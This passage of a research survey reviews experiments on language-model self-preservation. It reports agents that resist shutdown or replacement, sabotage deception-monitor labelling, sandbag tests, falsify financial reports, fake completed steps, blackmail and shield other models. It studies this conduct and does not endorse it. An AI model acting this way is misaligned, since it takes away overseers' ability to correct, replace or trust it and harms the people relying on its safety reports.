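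Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider a closer union than either model does. They argue that humans and AI might one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, and they compare this to the origin of mitochondria. If humans and AI could reproduce only together, an AI lineage could no longer gain by outgrowing the people it depended on. The idea is still speculative, and humans in such a union might have no more independence than mitochondria do.

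## What language models choose when their operation conflicts with human interests

Researchers can test whether today's language models act as if their interests were tied to ours. They set up situations in which serving people means the model is shut down, loses resources or is replaced, and record what it does.

### Agents that must act against themselves

In *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from six developers on 142 scenarios in which an agent has to make a decision about itself. In one scenario, an AI agent in a hospital pharmacy finds a problem with its own dose checks. It should file a safety report, but filing it will lead to the agent's permanent shutdown. A simulated human leaves the decision to the agent and then stays silent.

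The agents had simulated tools, so the researchers could check what each one did as well as what it wrote. A judge model rated how far the agent went to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The researchers then used fixed rules to check whether the step people needed had happened. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of those, or about 18% of all episodes, the step people needed never happened.

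These rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to encourage self-preservation. In the basic version, deletion is permanent, nobody will review what the agent did, and the fallback will probably fail. For 12 scenarios they also wrote variants that each relaxed one of eight pressures. Six of the variants are shown here:

| Change to the scenario | Episodes in which self-preservation blocked the step |
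|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The agent faces restriction, not deletion | 12% |
| A reliable fallback covers the agent's work | 16% |
| The step happens unless the agent blocks it | 16% |
| The human puts the people at risk first | 17% |
| A better successor is already available | 19% |
| An outside reviewer will read the full log | 20% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. What the agent stood to lose mattered most, while the prospect of an outside review made little difference.

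To find out whom the agents were protecting, Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who would bear the cost:

| Decision | First version | Rate | Second version | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a deception detector | It will monitor the agent | 21% | It will monitor another agent or a person | 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion | 24% | The score changes nothing | 5% |
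| Delete its own memory | The memory holds a free clinic's only notes | 54% | It holds no such notes | 10% |
| Choose what survives a cost cut | The rules remove an ordinary tool | 64% | The rules remove the agent | 51% |

In the top two rows, agents sabotaged the work more often when it threatened them, by labelling deceptive transcripts as honest or giving wrong answers on purpose. In the bottom row, agents protected an ordinary tool more often than themselves. That difference could be chance, but even equal rates would suggest that some of what looks like self-preservation may be reluctance to remove anything useful.

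The case of the clinic's notes comes closest to tying human and AI interests together. Agents resisted deletion about five times as often when people would lose something too, as we would expect if an AI valued its operation as a means of helping people. But concern for people can also give an AI a reason to disobey them. Many agents kept or copied the memory they had been told to delete, when they could have protected the clinic by telling the human about the notes.

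The agents' statements often did not match their actions. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did. In 9%, it falsely claimed to have taken a step, and in 13%, it used the right tool but changed what it submitted, for example by leaving important facts out of a report.

Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation broadly. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates, 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. The researchers counted this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, though many users would welcome it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar rate, 64%, but it acted covertly in 55% of its cases and interfered directly with its removal in 46%. One small model, GPT-4.1-mini, played every human, and most models ran each scenario only twice.

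### The same upgrade seen from both sides

A model can have good reasons to advise against its own replacement, since switching systems takes work and might introduce faults. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) separated such reasons from bias by asking each model about the same upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The replacement always had a higher average test score, by up to five percentage points. If a model rejects the upgrade as the current system but recommends it as the replacement, it has given different advice on the same evidence.

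Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering, and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When biased models played the current system, they warned of switching costs and risks that the prompt had not mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement.

Migliarini and colleagues then made the scenario riskier for people by telling six models that the current system was more likely to produce malicious or vulnerable code. The bias rose in three models and fell in the other three, but never dropped below 30%.

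A low score isn't always a good sign, because an AI that accepts replacement by a worse system serves people no better than one that resists replacement. When the researchers gave models their real names and real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower test results.

The replacement role may also account for some of the bias. Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge the upgrade as outsiders. In the most biased models, the outsider's advice differed mainly from the current system's. But when the improvement was small, gpt-oss-20b as an outsider mostly agreed with the current system, which suggests that the model favored the upgrade too strongly when playing the replacement.

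As in Hao and Ho's experiments, a model's choices seem to depend on what it treats as itself. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that the replacement was a fine-tuned version of the current model cut its bias from 33.2% to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%. A developer could get models to accept replacement more often by presenting each new model as a continuation of the last. That would make upgrades easier, but it would not make the models care more about people.

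### Choosing between dismissal and harm

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a more direct choice between their own survival and other people's interests. They began with a simulated company whose AI agent reported its annual results. The agent knew that the company would dismiss it after consecutive losses and that its work might not be fully monitored. The researchers tested four models five times each. All of them reported accurately in two profitable years. By the third year of losses, the agent reported a false profit in 14 of the 20 runs, and in 9 it also overwrote the original financial data. The threat of dismissal also applied in the profitable years, so this comparison doesn't show whether the agents lied to keep their jobs or to give the board better news.

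Lu and colleagues then gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas, each with a safe option that might lead to the model's shutdown and a risky one that kept it running at society's expense. They asked for two answers, a "superficial" one that users would see and an "inner" one that nobody would. The results for four models show how much the two could differ:

| Model | Risky choice, visible answer | Risky choice, hidden answer | Refused to choose |
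|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |

Asking a model for a hidden thought may prompt it to invent one that contrasts with its public answer, which could explain the alarming figures for GPT-5-Chat. The results for Qwen3-30B Thinking support this explanation, because its hidden answers were much safer than its visible ones. If hidden answers revealed a model's real motives, this model would have been pretending to be worse than it was. When Lu and colleagues asked three small models for a single answer, the models took the risky option in only 4% to 8% of cases, compared with 14% to 46% of their hidden answers. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts. The fabricated accounts are stronger evidence, since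 those agents were doing their assigned job and nobody asked them to imagine a secret motive.

### Two simulations with older models

Two studies from 2025 placed language models in survival games. The models they used are now old, so the results are more useful for designing such tests than for understanding current systems.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of one model in a shared environment for 13 turns. Each copy used one unit of power per turn and was removed if it ran out. Copies could draw from a shared battery or take ten units from a forbidden grid that, according to the prompt, powered hospitals and homes. Even in the scarcest version, all four could survive without the grid by sharing the battery equally.

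The 11 models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it 31.3 times per run when power was scarce, or on about 60% of the group's turns, but still did so 19.7 times when every copy already had enough power to reach the end. Most of the harm therefore had little to do with survival. The models that didn't tap the grid often failed to survive, because the copies almost never shared power. Human and AI survival were compatible in this game, but the models rarely achieved both.

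Mohammadi and Yavari also tried giving models something like a conscience. The program told a copy that it felt guilty and had an impulse to put things right after it tapped the grid, and that it felt satisfied after it cooperated. These messages cut Qwen's taps in the scarce version from 31.3 to 6.9 per run. Putting the same moral and emotional directions in the initial prompt reduced them only to 20.8, partly because some copies planned to do the harm first and make up for it later. Unlike the distress that coupled agents share with a partner, the guilt concerned the copy's own conduct, so the program had to recognise the harmful act.

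*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes experiments in which AI agents could harm other AI agents, but not people. They took place in a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of agents competing for food. In one test, two agents started with little energy and no food in sight, and could share energy or kill each other for it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3%. When "You are a player in a simulation game" was added to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without the added sentence. All the rates in this test are multiples of a sixth, which suggests that each rests on very few trials.

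Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials, but in every trial when the path was safe. This may not have been a failure to serve the user, since an agent that died could not bring back the treasure. Even the models that always complied got only about 7 steps north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path.

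### Working out a model's values from its choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a model's whole utility function, whereas survival games test one conflict at a time. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

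A model sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so the method treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns the gap between the two means into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. A computer program searches for the means and variances that best fit all the answers. If they predict answers it has not yet seen, the model's preferences are consistent enough to describe with a utility function.

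Larger models fitted this description better. The largest models' choices were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions instead, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The researchers then compared different amounts of different goods by fitting a curve for each good, U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity and a and b are constants for that good. Suppose a model's utility for N years of healthy life is ln(N) if a person gets them and ln(N) + 0.7 if the model does. One year for the model then has about the same utility as two for the person, because ln(2) is about 0.7. Both utilities are on the model's own scale, so this method doesn't require comparing two agents' utilities.

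By this method, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. It valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. More capable models were less willing to accept changes to their values, as Omohundro's argument predicts. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this is a preference about the future, not evidence that models resist retraining.

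The exchange rates deserve more caution than the finding that larger models are more consistent. If the curves have different slopes, the rate changes with the amount being compared, and a single figure hides this. Suppose years for the model were instead worth 0.5 × ln(N) + 0.7. One year for the model would still be worth two for the person, which looks selfish, but a hundred years for the model would be worth only about twenty for the person, which looks generous.

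The preferences a model appears to have also depend on how the question is framed. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked "A" would seem indifferent even if it had not compared the options. If asked outright, GPT-4o might also deny that it values one country's people above another's. In the test for bias about upgrades, many models reverse a preference when the prompt gives them a different role, so a utility function fitted to answers in one role may not predict choices in another.

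Later work gives partial support. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found substantial incoherence even in capable models, though reasoning reduced it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue more broadly that questionnaire answers do not capture how safely an agent will act. Many of the agents Zhang and colleagues studied promised one thing and did another, which supports their argument.

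### What seems to be good or bad for a model

Human and AI welfare can be tied together only if something counts as the AI doing well or badly. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren and colleagues measured *functional wellbeing*, the extent to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. They compared which experiences models preferred, how models described their own state, the tone of the models' replies, and whether models ended a conversation when they could. These measures agreed more closely in larger models, but they don't show whether a model feels anything.

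| Interaction | Wellbeing score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Providing therapy | +0.75 |
| Coding or debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempting to bypass safety rules | −1.63 |

Some of these scores resemble a tie to human welfare, since models score low when a user is in crisis and high when a user shares something good. But a model could avoid the bad experience by helping or by leaving, and Ren and colleagues found that models try to end bad conversations when they can. Sanyal's coupled agent has the same weakness because it acts to lower its own distress. The positive score for therapy is more encouraging because it suggests that helping someone in difficulty need not count as a bad experience.

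The tie between human and AI survival looks weaker when models have a competing preference. Ren and colleagues searched for the text and images that models would prefer most strongly, which they call "euphorics". One was a description of sunlight, fresh bread and good company. In contrived comparisons, models chose such text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that models also preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to inputs about curing cancer. Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that when researchers promised more euphorics, some models became more willing to carry out requests they would normally refuse. The comparisons were hypothetical, but if models acted on these preferences, anyone who could supply the right input might gain their cooperation.

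Jhaveri and colleagues studied a link in the other direction, from how a model is faring to how it treats its instructions. When they repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the model expressed more frustration and broke rules more often. The rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Training the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both effects. They describe the results as preliminary.

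Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a pattern of activations associated with pain. Artificially strengthening it raised the share of harmful choices from at most 4% to between 25% and 75%. Without that intervention, the models never chose the harmful option, even in conversations that activated the pattern. People may therefore have a practical reason to keep AI systems in a good state, whether or not the systems can feel anything, but this doesn't give AI systems a reason to look after people.

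Some models also protect other models that an operator has asked them to shut down, so an AI's apparent loyalties may extend to other AIs before they extend to people.

### Preference, role-play, confusion or a test

The simplest explanation for all this behaviour is self-preservation. Other possible explanations are that the instructions were unclear, that the models were playing a part, or that they recognised the situation as a test.

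Unclear instructions explain some of this behavior. If an agent is told both to finish a task and to allow its own shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggested in 2025 that this ambiguity explained an early reported case of models resisting shutdown. According to Zhang and colleagues, later work by Schlatter and colleagues found that stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced sabotage in most models but didn't eliminate it. When Migliarini and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to accept replacement, bias fell from 33.2% to 3.2% in the version that reasons before answering, and from 76.6% to 32.1% in the version that doesn't.

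Role-play is harder to rule out. Human writing is full of characters who fight to survive, including fictional robots, and a model may be continuing that kind of story. GPT-4o's sudden restraint in the "simulation game" fits this explanation, as does the written reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B, which kept returning to its assigned goal and included plans to hide its actions. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that expressions of wellbeing might likewise come from a character, and that what is good for the character may not be good for the system behind it. Ren also accepted that training could have taught models to sound pleased or distressed. Whether a model is role-playing matters for deciding if it has welfare, but matters less for safety, because an agent that is only playing a character who wants to survive can still falsify a safety report.

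Awareness of being tested probably isn't the main cause of self-preservation. In the episodes for which Zhang and colleagues had the models' reasoning, Kimi K3 called the situation a probable test 95% of the time but showed self-preservation 29% of the time. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 98% and 48%. In a separate check, telling agents that they were being evaluated lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. If anything, models seem to behave better when they suspect a test. In an earlier experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it called it an evaluation. If that holds more widely, tests could underestimate the problem.

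The best evidence for a real preference is that some agents respond specifically to their own fate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced deletion with restriction, the share of episodes in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. Under restriction, gpt-oss-120b mentioned its own survival in its reasoning in 4% of episodes, compared with at least 45% under every other condition. The model's reasoning was mainly about survival in 35 of its self-preservation episodes, but it told the human so in only 17.

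Lu and colleagues found related evidence inside three small models. They identified a pattern of activations associated with self-preservation. Strengthening it made risky choices more common, and suppressing it made them rarer. The pattern therefore influences the choice, but it could as easily reflect a character the models were playing as a lasting preference.

A sharper test would vary the threat to the agent and the harm to people separately. Different motives predict different patterns:

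| What the agent values | Deletion, people unaffected | Deletion, people harmed | Brief pause, people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own operation | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| People's welfare | Complies | Resists | Resists |
| Obedience | Complies | Complies | Complies |

Zhang and colleagues' variants come close to this design. Across all 15 models, resistance fell both when the threat became milder and when a fallback protected the work, which suggests mixed motives. Part of this mix comes from differences between models. Making the threat milder cut outcome-blocking self-preservation by 39 percentage points in Claude Haiku 5.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro barely responded to any of the eight changes. Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol most often cited other people as their reason for resisting.

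Researchers could check whether a preference is lasting or part of a role by repeating the test with the same model playing different characters, and by seeing whether its written choices predict what it does with tools. They could place the decision inside long stretches of ordinary work to reduce the chance that the model acts differently because it suspects a test. They would also need scenarios in which the model could keep running without people's help, because a model that treats people well only while it depends on them would pass all the tests described here.

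### Whether newer models do better

Some newer models show much less self-preservation. Gemini 4 Argon showed it in 4% of Zhang and colleagues' episodes, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 64% for the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also had low rates. When they did resist, they argued or delayed but never acted covertly or interfered with their own removal.

But progress is uneven. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a higher rate than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, had a lower rate than ten of the other 14. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, bias rose from 20.3% in GPT-5.1-Chat to 61.3% in its successor, GPT-5.2-Chat. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models in the same family tended to make more risky choices in their hidden answers. These differences suggest that a model's training matters more than its age or capability.
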